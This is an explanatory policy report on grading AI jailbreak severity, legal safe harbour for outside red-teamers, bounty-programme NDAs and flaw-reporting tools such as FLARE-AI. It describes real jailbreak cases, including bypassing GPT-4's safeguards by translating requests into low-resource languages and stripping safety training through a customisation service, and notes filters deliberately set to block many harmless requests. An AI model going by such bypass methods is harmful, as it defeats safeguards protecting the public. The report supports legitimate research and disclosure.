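Someone has to decide how serious each report is, because companies receive more jailbreaks than they can treat as emergencies. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

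Developers currently grade reported flaws themselves, usually by criteria they do not publish. In its biological bounty, Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the model's answers are, and makes the final judgement itself. OpenAI's biological bounty also uses a rubric that participants cannot see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say standards differ so much that a top-severity finding at one developer might barely interest another.

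A developer has reasons to mark a finding down, because a high grade costs it money, may require an expensive fix, and undermines any claim that its safeguards withstood expert testing. But a company known for unfair grading will lose good researchers, and a malicious researcher might sell the jailbreak instead of reporting it. The incentive to grade fairly is weaker than it would be in an ordinary market, because researchers can't compare their grades with anyone else's.

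Companies may have good reason to keep some criteria secret, since a detailed rubric for weapons questions would show readers which pieces of information matter most. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask for a more limited public rubric that lets a specialist judge whether a finding qualifies as severe. They would also let researchers appeal to an independent expert. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and it would have to count such cases in published statistics. Companies would still grade their own flaws, but outsiders could see if they persistently graded them too low.

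### How a jailbreak report took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026 the lack of an agreed standard had consequences well beyond one researcher's reward. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Within days, US officials heard that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. CNAS also mentions researchers at several other companies.

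According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable the model. On Friday 12 June, it barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either version. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), who was running a script to detect when Fable 5 stopped responding, recorded losing access at 9:59 that evening, Eastern time. CNAS describes the ban as the first use of export controls to restrict an AI model.

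Anthropic and the government described the same finding very differently. Anthropic said at first that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak, while officials stressed that the report came from a highly credible partner. Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs Luta Security, said she was the only outside expert to have read Amazon's paper and denied that it described a jailbreak, according to *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026). Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* called the jailbreak minor at most, but acknowledged knowing little about the specifics.

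Part of this dispute is over what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It says the Amazon technique unlocked only requests blocked as part of this safety margin. The technique still bypassed the filters, so it was a jailbreak on the usual definition, even if the work it unlocked was routine. The important disagreement was over severity, and Anthropic had the better evidence on that because it could name weaker models that produced the same results. Anthropic was also defending its own product, but anyone with access to the paper and those models could repeat the comparison.

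The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Fortune's report, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), called the result a fragile truce.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Software companies have long had a shared scale for rating flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* had already proposed an equivalent for jailbreaks, but the industry had not agreed on one. While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Anthropic's published draft covers only cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

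An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do the same | Output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
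| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is graded CJS-0 and grading stops. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Staff may raise that level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another known weakness.

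Suppose a researcher finds a prompting method that gets a model to identify serious software flaws no other available tool can find. The capability gain is high, though it would be lower if many of the flaws were imaginary and an expert had to sort through them. Breadth is fairly high too, because the method works on several types of flaw. Ease of weaponisation is low because the method takes hours of skilled prompting. She has told only the company, so discoverability is zero. The total might put the jailbreak at medium.

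If someone then posts the method online, discoverability reaches its maximum and the level may rise, even though the model itself has not changed. If another company later releases a model that finds the same flaws for anyone who asks, the capability gain falls to zero and the jailbreak is downgraded to informational. This is a reasonable way to measure the danger on a given day, but it means that a researcher who keeps quiet may get a lower grade for her finding. If the company is slow to respond, publishing the method could get it handled sooner.

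The ban on lowering the level is a useful protection against a company that wants to play down an embarrassing result. The protection is only partial, because the same company chooses the four scores. A sceptical assessor can keep a finding at CJS-0 by deciding that existing tools are almost as good.

### Other proposals for grading jailbreaks

CNAS's proposal, published during the suspension, would have the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receive reports, reproduce each attack and test it on other companies' models. The agencies would judge how universal the jailbreak is, how dangerous its results are and how many people could obtain it. They would also assess whether it works only in a single exchange or through an agent's long task. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for this distinction.

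Under this arrangement, the developer would no longer grade flaws reported in its own models. But CAISI belongs to the department that restricted Fable 5, so a developer might reasonably doubt its independence too. Still, the proposal would have required officials to reproduce Amazon's finding and compare it with other models, a comparison missing from the argument in June.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the industry's own framework for grading AI jailbreaks in November 2026. According to Kumari in *Explained*, it aims to provide a common method of measuring severity and to help developers see which weaknesses need attention. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's framework has four comparable scores, each from zero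 to three, which combine into a rating from low to critical.

The Forum defines some of the scores more precisely. A jailbreak gets three for capability gain if it lets the model carry out attacks about as well as it could without safeguards. It gets three for scope if it works without redesign for at least two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. The baseline includes what an attacker could buy on the black market, so help with a crude attack that criminals already sell as a service would score zero. The Forum says that a jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful and that companies should still deal with it through their ordinary policies.

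The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on this first version before then. Its scale, like Anthropic's, covers only cyberattacks, so researchers who submit biological jailbreaks to Anthropic's or OpenAI's bounty still cannot read the rubric used to grade their work.

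## Legal protection for outside researchers

A researcher often has to break an AI company's rules to find something to report. To show that a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent, she has to get it to start explaining, which the company's terms of service forbid. The company could welcome her report, close her account or sue her. If it has promised a safe harbour, she knows before she starts that it won't sue.

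### What a good-faith tester risks

The most immediate legal risk for researchers is breach of contract. Doing something an AI company's usage policy prohibits also breaches its terms of service, which allows the company to close the researcher's account or sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney all prohibited common ways of finding model flaws, including jailbreaking. According to Stanford University's AI research institute, HAI, companies' rules did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

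Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, so nobody else can check how many suspensions there were or whether the companies had other reasons for them. The one case they describe is that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. He helped show that Midjourney's model reproduced copyrighted images, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. Because Midjourney gave no refunds, the suspensions soon cost hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.

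A company could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, which covers people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The law does not clearly apply to a jailbreaker who has an account and types ordinary sentences into it. The Supreme Court made it harder to apply in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a person exceeds her access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to her, but not by merely using permitted access for a forbidden purpose. The ruling is more reassuring for someone who gets a model to give a forbidden answer than for someone who extracts another customer's conversations. Companies can still make the accusation. When OpenAI asked a court to dismiss the New York Times' copyright lawsuit in February 2024, it alleged that the newspaper's research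 into its model amounted to hacking.

Copyright law is another possible basis for a claim. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It is doubtful whether a safety filter is such a measure, but the section hampered ordinary security researchers enough that they asked for an exemption. In 2023 a petitioner requested another exemption, for research into bias in generative AI, and the Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024.

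Violations of either law can also be crimes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. It defined this as testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw in a way designed to avoid harm. The definition clearly covers a researcher who finds a security flaw in a server, and arguably one who finds a jailbreak, but is a poor fit for someone testing whether a model marks down job applicants with foreign-sounding names. In CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, which had pressed the department for guidance on AI systems, says that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The policy also only describes how prosecutors will use their discretion, and a later administration could change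 it.

Researchers may also be overlooking fraud law. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) argues that nobody has properly examined how fraud law applies to common research methods. The paper reports a popular belief that researchers mostly face civil claims because the CFAA and DMCA now apply to less of their work. The risk of fraud liability is easiest to see in work that involves deception, such as studies of phishing.

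A tester in the United States is much more likely to lose her account than to be taken to court. Longpre and colleagues found suspensions at four companies but no lawsuit by an AI developer against someone who had tested its model in good faith. The legal risk still matters, because a graduate student who can't afford a lawyer may stop testing after one threatening letter.

### Legal and technical safe harbour

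Longpre and colleagues divide protection into a legal safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, and a technical safe harbour, which is a promise not to suspend or restrict the accounts of people doing good-faith research. A researcher with only the legal safe harbour could lose her account, which she may need for the rest of her work, and have no legal recourse.

They offer model wording for both. Under the legal promise, the company would

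- neither threaten nor bring legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure policy,
- make no DMCA claim against them for getting round its technical protections,
- treat their research as authorised under the CFAA and similar state laws,
- waive any terms of use that would prohibit the research, for that purpose only, and
- make it known that they acted in good faith if someone else sues them.

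The last promise is needed because a company can waive only its own legal claims. It cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, or a publisher from suing over a book the model has reproduced. Some images and videos are illegal to generate even for a test, and Longpre and colleagues say that protecting researchers from criminal liability may require legislation.

Under the technical promise, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would not restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt the company. It would also run an access programme with independent review, offer appeals against suspensions, and reinstate researchers whom it had wrongly penalised.

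In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly, stop if they came across other people's data, and keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues took most of these duties from existing rules for security research. The main change is that the protection would extend to any behaviour that the usage policy forbids.

### The case for both promises

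The argument starts from the claim that AI models need testers whom the company did not choose. Longpre and colleagues list flaws that outsiders found after release. One group got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages with little training data. Others removed a model's safety training through the developer's own customisation service. A company's own team may be too small or too similar in background to anticipate how people around the world will use a product, and testers who depend on the company for work have a reason not to embarrass it. The need for outside testers is the best-supported part of the argument, and the companies have said much the same. OpenAI, for instance, states in its publication policy that the wider world should be able to evaluate its products for safety and bias.

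It is harder to show that the current rules deter such testing. Longpre et al. rely on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues who test AI models. Some researchers said they wait to see what happens to whoever goes first, or study milder attacks than the ones they think important. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts. The sample leaves out anyone who gave up such research altogether, as Longpre et al. acknowledge, so it may understate the problem. But the participants have an interest in fewer restrictions, and the paper cites dozens of published studies that the rules did not prevent. The discussions are good evidence that the rules affect what researchers study and share, but they can't show how much research the rules have prevented.

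Researchers' choice of models also provides some indirect evidence. Much of the work they knew of was on Meta's Llama models, which anyone can download and test without an account, or on OpenAI's, where enforcement was often lax. But Llama also gives researchers deeper access and OpenAI has very popular products, so fear of suspension is only one possible explanation.

Longpre and colleagues then argue that existing protection misses the people who need it. They compared seven companies in March 2024.

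| Company | Legal safe harbour | Explains how it enforces its rules | Gives some reason for blocking a user | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and academic research on model safety | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Google | None | No | Partly | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Partly | Yes |
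| Midjourney | None | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | None, but the usage policy allows adversarial testing | No | No | No |

Anthropic and Meta also kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues consider this the most important thing to change, because a researcher can't rely on a promise if the company can decide afterwards that it didn't apply to her. Cohere allowed people to stress-test its models if they immediately reported any output that broke its rules and used that output only to document the attack. This permission was more useful to a jailbreaker than Anthropic's formal safe harbour, although Cohere did not promise not to sue.

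OpenAI had added model safety research to its safe harbour in late January 2024, after reading an early draft of the paper. Stanford HAI reports that more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection in March 2024. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case to American policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but does not yet do the same for AI safety research. OpenAI's change suggests that persuasion can work on a company that already has a bounty programme and whose lawyers are willing to revise its terms.

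### Could malicious users hide behind a safe harbour?

Longpre and colleagues argue that a company's promise not to sue researchers would not protect criminals who claim to be researchers, because the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold weapons instructions, or published a method without telling the company, would break the conditions and lose the protection. The argument comes from an earlier proposal for research on social media platforms.

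The reply is convincing for the legal promise. Someone who wants to build a weapon would try without the company's permission, and the promise would not protect him once his purpose came out. If he has already obtained what he wanted, neither judging him afterwards nor suing him can undo the harm. The promise makes an attack easier only if it makes staff reluctant to investigate, and nothing in the model wording prevents them from investigating.

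The technical promise is harder to defend because the company has to act before it knows who the user is. A tester and an attacker may send the same prompts for a week, and monitoring like Inflection's tripwires would flag both.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register in advance, giving their names, institution, account and timetable, and the sensitive topics they plan to test. If the company's systems flagged an account, staff would look for a matching registration and could suspend the account as usual if they found none. Otherwise, they would check whether the prompts matched the stated plan, whether the researcher belonged to a recognised institution, and whether the researcher had broken the disclosure rules. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, and get an answer within a fixed time such as 30 days.

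Another option is to let universities or non-profits decide who gets access. Each would have its own keys to the model and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data. Handing over these decisions would also stop the company from excluding its critics, unless it chose friendly partners.

Both schemes would make it easier to tell testers from attackers, but they would do little for a hobbyist or an independent security consultant. Someone who discovered a jailbreak by accident could not have registered in advance either. A fair appeals process would help these people more, since it doesn't require them to plan ahead. Longpre and colleagues concede that the trade-off between wider research and possible misuse needs more empirical study.

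### Are selective access programmes enough?

A company may prefer to choose its testers, so that it can check who they are, agree on what they will test and authorise them explicitly. This removes most of the legal uncertainty. It is a good approach for the most dangerous subjects, because few people would want thousands of anonymous users to practise extracting advice on pathogens, even with good intentions. OpenAI has turned its biological-risk bounty for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private programme for newer models, starting with GPT-5.6, and has doubled the top reward to $50,000 for both models.

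The drawback is that the company also chooses what researchers investigate. OpenAI's biological bounty rewards jailbreaks that defeat a challenge OpenAI defined. In its separate network of outside red-teamers, OpenAI commissions the work and decides who does it, and some members work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop. People in these programmes are unlikely to discover a danger that OpenAI has not thought of, because they are not paid to look for one.

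Admission can also be unfair. Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps them get into its programmes. They also say that companies often don't notify the applicants they reject. Overloaded staff could explain the silence, but a researcher still waiting for an answer has to choose between doing nothing and testing without permission.

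Regulation does not necessarily solve this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to give the EU a detailed description of their internal or external adversarial testing. A company could meet this requirement using only testers it had hired.

Selective programmes work best alongside a safe harbour. A company can restrict the most hazardous tests to people it has vetted and still promise not to punish outsiders who report flaws responsibly.

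### The companies' wording compared

The texts that companies have published since 2024 differ mainly in whether they protect people who test a model's behaviour. The table compares three of them with a standard text that HackerOne offers its customers.

| Text | Research protected | Effect on the terms of service | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, bounty terms as of July 2024 | Security flaws and "model issues research" | The bounty policy overrides conflicting agreements | Researchers must use their own accounts and report unconditionally |
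| Anthropic, disclosure policy of February 2025 | Technical flaws only | No waiver | Anthropic alone judges good faith; residents of sanctioned countries do not qualify |
| Thinking Machines Lab, disclosure policy | Security flaws only | Waived as far as necessary to disclose a flaw | Knowingly accepting a risk of harm to people is not good faith |
| HackerOne, AI research text of 2026 | Model behaviour, unintended outputs and safety bypasses | Limited exemptions | Covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls |

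OpenAI's terms are the most helpful of the company texts to jailbreakers, because they protect jailbreak research even though OpenAI does not pay for it. It is less clear how this protection applies to OpenAI's newer programmes. The March 2026 announcement of the Safety Bug Bounty does not mention safe harbour, and the company's general page on reporting vulnerabilities refers readers to the bounty page for detailed rules. It would be wise for researchers to read the terms of the particular programme before they start.

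Anthropic's safe harbour is narrower in several ways. It excludes adversarial testing of the company's models, although Anthropic invites people to email it jailbreaks. Anyone who sends one has probably done the excluded testing. Anthropic may not have meant to threaten these researchers, and suing someone who had just helped it would be bad publicity. But it has not promised them legal protection, so they have to rely on its good sense.

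Even a security researcher gets less certainty from Anthropic's wording than from the model text. Anthropic promises not to take legal action, but it does not declare the research authorised, name the CFAA or DMCA, or waive its terms of service. It also makes compliance with all applicable laws a condition of good faith. This is slightly circular, because a researcher who worries that unauthorised testing breaks the law needs the company to authorise it. Anthropic does say that it will generally presume good faith if she follows its guidelines, and it gives an address where she can ask before proceeding. This gives her more assurance than if Anthropic had offered no guidance on how it would decide, but Anthropic still makes the final decision.

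Thinking Machines Lab names both laws and promises to speak up for researchers if someone else sues them. However, it waives its terms only as far as necessary to disclose a flaw, which does not clearly cover the testing beforehand. People who report model safety issues get no safe harbour.

The clearest information on Google and Meta is for March 2024. In a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, Google had no safe harbour at that time, and Meta's covered only privacy and security problems in its Llama 2 model.

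SpaceXAI's contact file, still published under the name xAI, lists a safety email address for reports of jailbreaks and prompt injections, and a HackerOne bounty for product security flaws. Companies usually attach a safe harbour to a specific programme, so someone who reports a jailbreak by email cannot assume that the bounty's terms protect her.

### HackerOne's standard text for AI research

Researchers could ask all developers to adopt the same text instead of negotiating with each one. In January, HackerOne (2026) launched such a text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it recognises good-faith AI research as authorised, refrains from legal action, grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and supports researchers if third parties bring claims over the authorised work. These promises closely resemble the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues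 proposed almost two years earlier. HackerOne says the text is in line with earlier recommendations to extend safe harbour to AI, including the memo by Klyman and colleagues and *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on third-party disclosure of AI flaws.

In the guidance accompanying the text, HackerOne says that a company should not decide unilaterally whether research was in good faith. If the company and the researcher disagree, they should look to established best practice. HackerOne also says that the company should not withdraw protection retroactively, or make it depend on terms that the researcher accepts only when she submits her report, by which time she has already done the testing.

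HackerOne's solution is incomplete. Two parties in a dispute may disagree about what best practice requires, and the guidance names no independent person to decide between them. It also lists no commitment to keep a researcher's account open. An exemption from the terms of service would remove the usual reason for suspending her account, but an automated system might suspend it anyway, and she would need an appeals process to get it back.

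Adopting HackerOne's AI safe harbour text does not change which systems or flaws are in a programme's scope. A company could display the badge and still exclude jailbreaks from its bounty. The text is meant to cover tests of safety bypasses, so a researcher might reasonably conclude that she is protected but won't be paid. She should ask first, as HackerOne advises for any borderline case.

Companies have to opt in to HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas its older safe harbour for security research is on by default in new programmes. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, which means Anthropic could adopt the AI version, not that it has. Researchers can check for the badge on a programme's page. A company that has adopted the AI version has to go through HackerOne to switch it off, which makes it slightly harder to withdraw quietly.

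All these promises appear in programme terms or templates for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy protects employees who report breaches from retaliation but has no similar protection for outsiders, and outside reporting is not among the nine elements that METR found across the frameworks. As a result, a company can weaken its protection for researchers without revising its framework. For example, Anthropic can change its disclosure policy at any time. It promises that the old version will continue to apply to flaws already disclosed, but that promise does not cover researchers who are still testing.

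## Confidentiality terms and the publication of flaws

A researcher may have to keep her findings secret even if the company has promised not to sue her. This duty usually comes from terms she accepts when she joins a bounty program or submits a report. The strictest terms apply to the most dangerous jailbreaks.

### What publishing a jailbreak achieves

Publishing a software flaw presses the company to fix it and alerts customers, but it may also show attackers how to get in. Publishing a jailbreak helps attackers at least as much, since they only have to copy the prompt, but it does less for potential victims, who can't install an update against a biological weapon. The people who can use the news are other developers, governments and businesses that have built products on the model, and the researcher could tell many of them privately.

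She can also put pressure on the company without publishing the prompt, for example by announcing that she reported a universal jailbreak in May and that it still works in August. Customers and regulators would have a reason to ask questions, although attackers would learn that there is something to look for. Publishing the method is much riskier than disclosing that a flaw exists or when it was fixed.

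The UK government said in 2023 that publication may not be justified for a flaw that is slow or impossible to fix. That position is sensible for the attack method, but it is harder to apply when several companies' models share the flaw. Suppose a jailbreak works on four models. One developer trains a filter against it in two weeks, another treats jailbreaks as a long-term research problem, and a third never replies. The fourth has let people download its model, so unprotected copies will stay in use whatever it does. A researcher who has to wait until all four have fixed the flaw will never be able to publish, but publishing after the first fix would expose the other three models.

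For such cases, the government suggested privately warning the authorities and other affected organisations. It added that significant restrictions on a model's use may be warranted if vulnerabilities remain and the model is dangerous enough. But nobody can restrict a model because of a flaw they don't know about, so keeping an unfixable flaw from the public is defensible only if the private warnings reach these organisations. A contract that stops the researcher from giving those warnings undermines the case for secrecy.

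### The terms on offer

The table compares four programmes at the two developers that pay for jailbreaks.

| Programme | NDA | What a researcher may publish | Reports to other developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological-risk bounty for GPT-5.5 | Yes | No findings without OpenAI's consent | No clear permission |
| Anthropic, biological-risk bounty | Yes | Only that the programme exists and that she takes part | No clear permission |
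| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | No | Her findings, once she has coordinated the timing with Anthropic | Explicitly allowed |
| Anthropic, technical flaws | None in the public terms | Her findings, once Anthropic has confirmed in writing | Explicitly allowed for similar flaws |

Anthropic forbids participants in its biological bounty from disclosing jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without permission. They must also keep quiet about the test questions, filters, models and other participants. Anthropic may use, share and publish their submissions indefinitely, so it could publish a paper about a jailbreak that its finder may not mention without permission. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

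Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether participants may warn a second developer about a jailbreak that also works on its models. Anthropic's wording fairly clearly forbids this, because telling OpenAI, for example, would be a disclosure outside the programme. A participant could argue that she had found a separate flaw in OpenAI's model, but few people would want to rely on that argument after signing the contract.

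It is also unclear whether the confidentiality rules cover jailbreaks that are already public. Anthropic intends the bounty partly as a central, legitimate channel for reporting these jailbreaks, but its published summary of the rules makes no exception for them. The full contract may do so, since NDAs usually exempt public information.

Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme is much more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since Anthropic launched the programme just after US export controls had taken Fable 5 offline. The timing fits that explanation, but the difference between cyber and biological risks may matter too. Anthropic cites a long-held view in the security community that responsibly publishing software vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers. Defenders have no remedy for a new pathogen as quick as a software patch. This is a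 good reason to keep the method of a biological jailbreak secret, but not to stop a participant from saying, after the flaw is fixed, that she got past the filter.

The terms of Anthropic's bounty for technical flaws could let the company delay publication indefinitely without refusing it. Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only that they coordinate the timing. But it also asks them not to tell anyone else that a flaw exists until it has confirmed in writing, and it sets no deadline for this confirmation.

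### The case against indefinite NDAs

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the NDAs in AI bounties, unlike ordinary embargoes, have no time limit and bar researchers from warning other affected parties. As a result, policymakers and the public can't tell how easily people get past the safeguards or how quickly companies respond. A company can announce that its filters withstood expert testing even when experts beat them, because the NDA prevents those experts from saying so.

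NDAs may also put good testers off. The bug bounty pioneer Katie Moussouris asks why anyone would sign one just to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when payment is uncertain. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found similar complaints on Hacker News, a technology forum, about OpenAI's biological bounty. One commenter was interested in the subject but thought an NDA was "a lot to ask". The comments don't show how many qualified people stayed away, since people with complaints are more likely to post.

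A stronger objection on the forum is that a participant whose submission OpenAI rejects gets no money, may still believe the flaw is real, and can't ask anyone outside the programme to check it. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* recommends that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with as much detail as is safe. Researchers could then see what qualifies and whether a company pays fairly. Participants can't publish such examples themselves while the NDA binds them.

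The NDA is supposed to keep dangerous methods private, but researchers who dislike its terms can refuse to sign and publish without going through the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that many jailbreakers post their findings on X. They also mention a security researcher who recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities, and present the case as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises to researchers.

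Anthropic says only that its NDA protects the programme's confidentiality, but some reasons for secrecy are clear. The test questions or a detailed grading rubric could guide an attacker, and details of the filters would make them easier to evade. A jailbreak that one developer has fixed may still work on another's model, perhaps with small changes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a jailbreak before it is fixed could cause serious harm.

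These are good reasons to keep prompts, answers and test questions secret, perhaps for years, but not to stop a participant from warning a government agency or the developer of another affected model.

### Narrower NDAs and a clearing house

As a short-term measure, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping NDAs but narrowing them. Researchers would still have to keep harmful answers and full prompts confidential. They could describe their work at a high level once the company had fixed the flaw or a disclosure period had run out. The NDA would also let them notify governments and submit the same jailbreak to other affected developers.

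Companies could make these changes just by rewriting their contracts, but they would need to define "high level". For some jailbreaks, a one-sentence description is enough to reproduce the attack. For example, a researcher who says that she translated her requests into a language with little training data has revealed most of the method. The company and the researcher could agree on a summary when she submits the report, with an outside specialist to settle disagreements.

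In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would verify researchers' identities, have them sign a narrower NDA, and grade their jailbreaks with help from outside specialists. It would then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo. During the embargo, it would help developers share remedies, for example by securely hosting data for training filters.

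Once the embargo ended, the researcher could publish with credit and receive a reward from a fund that the developers paid into. The clearing house would also publish figures for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. In the example of the jailbreak that works on four models, the researcher would report it once and all four developers would hear about it the same day.

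Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give developers "reasonable time" to fix a flaw, but that doesn't settle what to do when a developer can't fix it. The best available answer is probably to publish everything except the method. The clearing house would also need protection from its funders, because a developer that disliked its published figures could threaten to stop paying.

The large developers have already joined a shared body that handles flaws in other people's software. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that around 20 founding members, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites on 25 June 2026. Akrites gives critical open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, a shared incident response team and a single disclosure process. It is a useful precedent, but joining does not require a company to let outsiders decide when to publish flaws in its own models.

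### How FLARE-AI routes a report

FLARE-AI is a free tool for sending one report about an AI flaw to many recipients. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) released it as a demonstration on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. They estimate that filling in separate forms for a dozen organisations might take a researcher a day or more.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accept anonymous reports, while nine allow public disclosure. Recipients said that to decide which reports were urgent, they needed to know whether the reporter had already published the flaw or was about to, but only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms. The paper also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models might have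 the same flaw.

A FLARE-AI user first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site refers her to the authorities and does not accept the report, because merely possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise she fills in six required fields and any optional ones she chooses, up to about 30 in all.

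FLARE-AI turns a researcher's answers into a standard report that other software can read. She can download the report without leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's servers and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list. The tool preselects recipients based on the affected model and the type of flaw.

One possible recipient of reports is the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which runs CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a recipient can deal with the flaw directly or coordinate its disclosure and repair among the affected companies. CERT/CC already does this for software flaws through the online platform VINCE.

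For many model flaws, CERT/CC's 45-day rule would put useful pressure on developers, and none of the biological bounties puts similar pressure on them. But publishing a working method for extracting weapons advice would be dangerous, so CERT/CC would need to leave the method out or make an exception to the rule.

AI developers helped to design FLARE-AI, but it is less clear how many will use it. Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, including staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Cohere and NVIDIA. They say that several organisations they worked with have committed to connecting to the routing system. At its release, however, the demonstration delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and Zhu and colleagues did not name them in the announcement. Connecting to FLARE-AI does not commit a developer to replying or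 fixing the flaw.

Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs. They tested early versions by asking security researchers to report real flaws they had already found, and used the feedback to remove confusing terms and add missing options. They acknowledge that gathering reports in one place could attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally, but every extra recipient has a copy that could leak.

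FLARE-AI cannot help a researcher whose contract forbids her to tell anyone but the developer about a flaw. A participant in one of the biological bounties would probably breach her NDA if she used FLARE-AI to send her jailbreak to CERT/CC without permission.

### When an AI developer finds the flaw

AI developers also use their models to find flaws in other people's software. They must then decide whether to publish those flaws, as outside researchers must when they report flaws to an AI company, but the developers write their own rules.

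OpenAI announced its rules in June 2025. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company left the timing of publication open by default because it expected its models to find more flaws, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix. Under the September version of its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI reports flaws privately and usually publishes them only with the consent of the software's maintainer.

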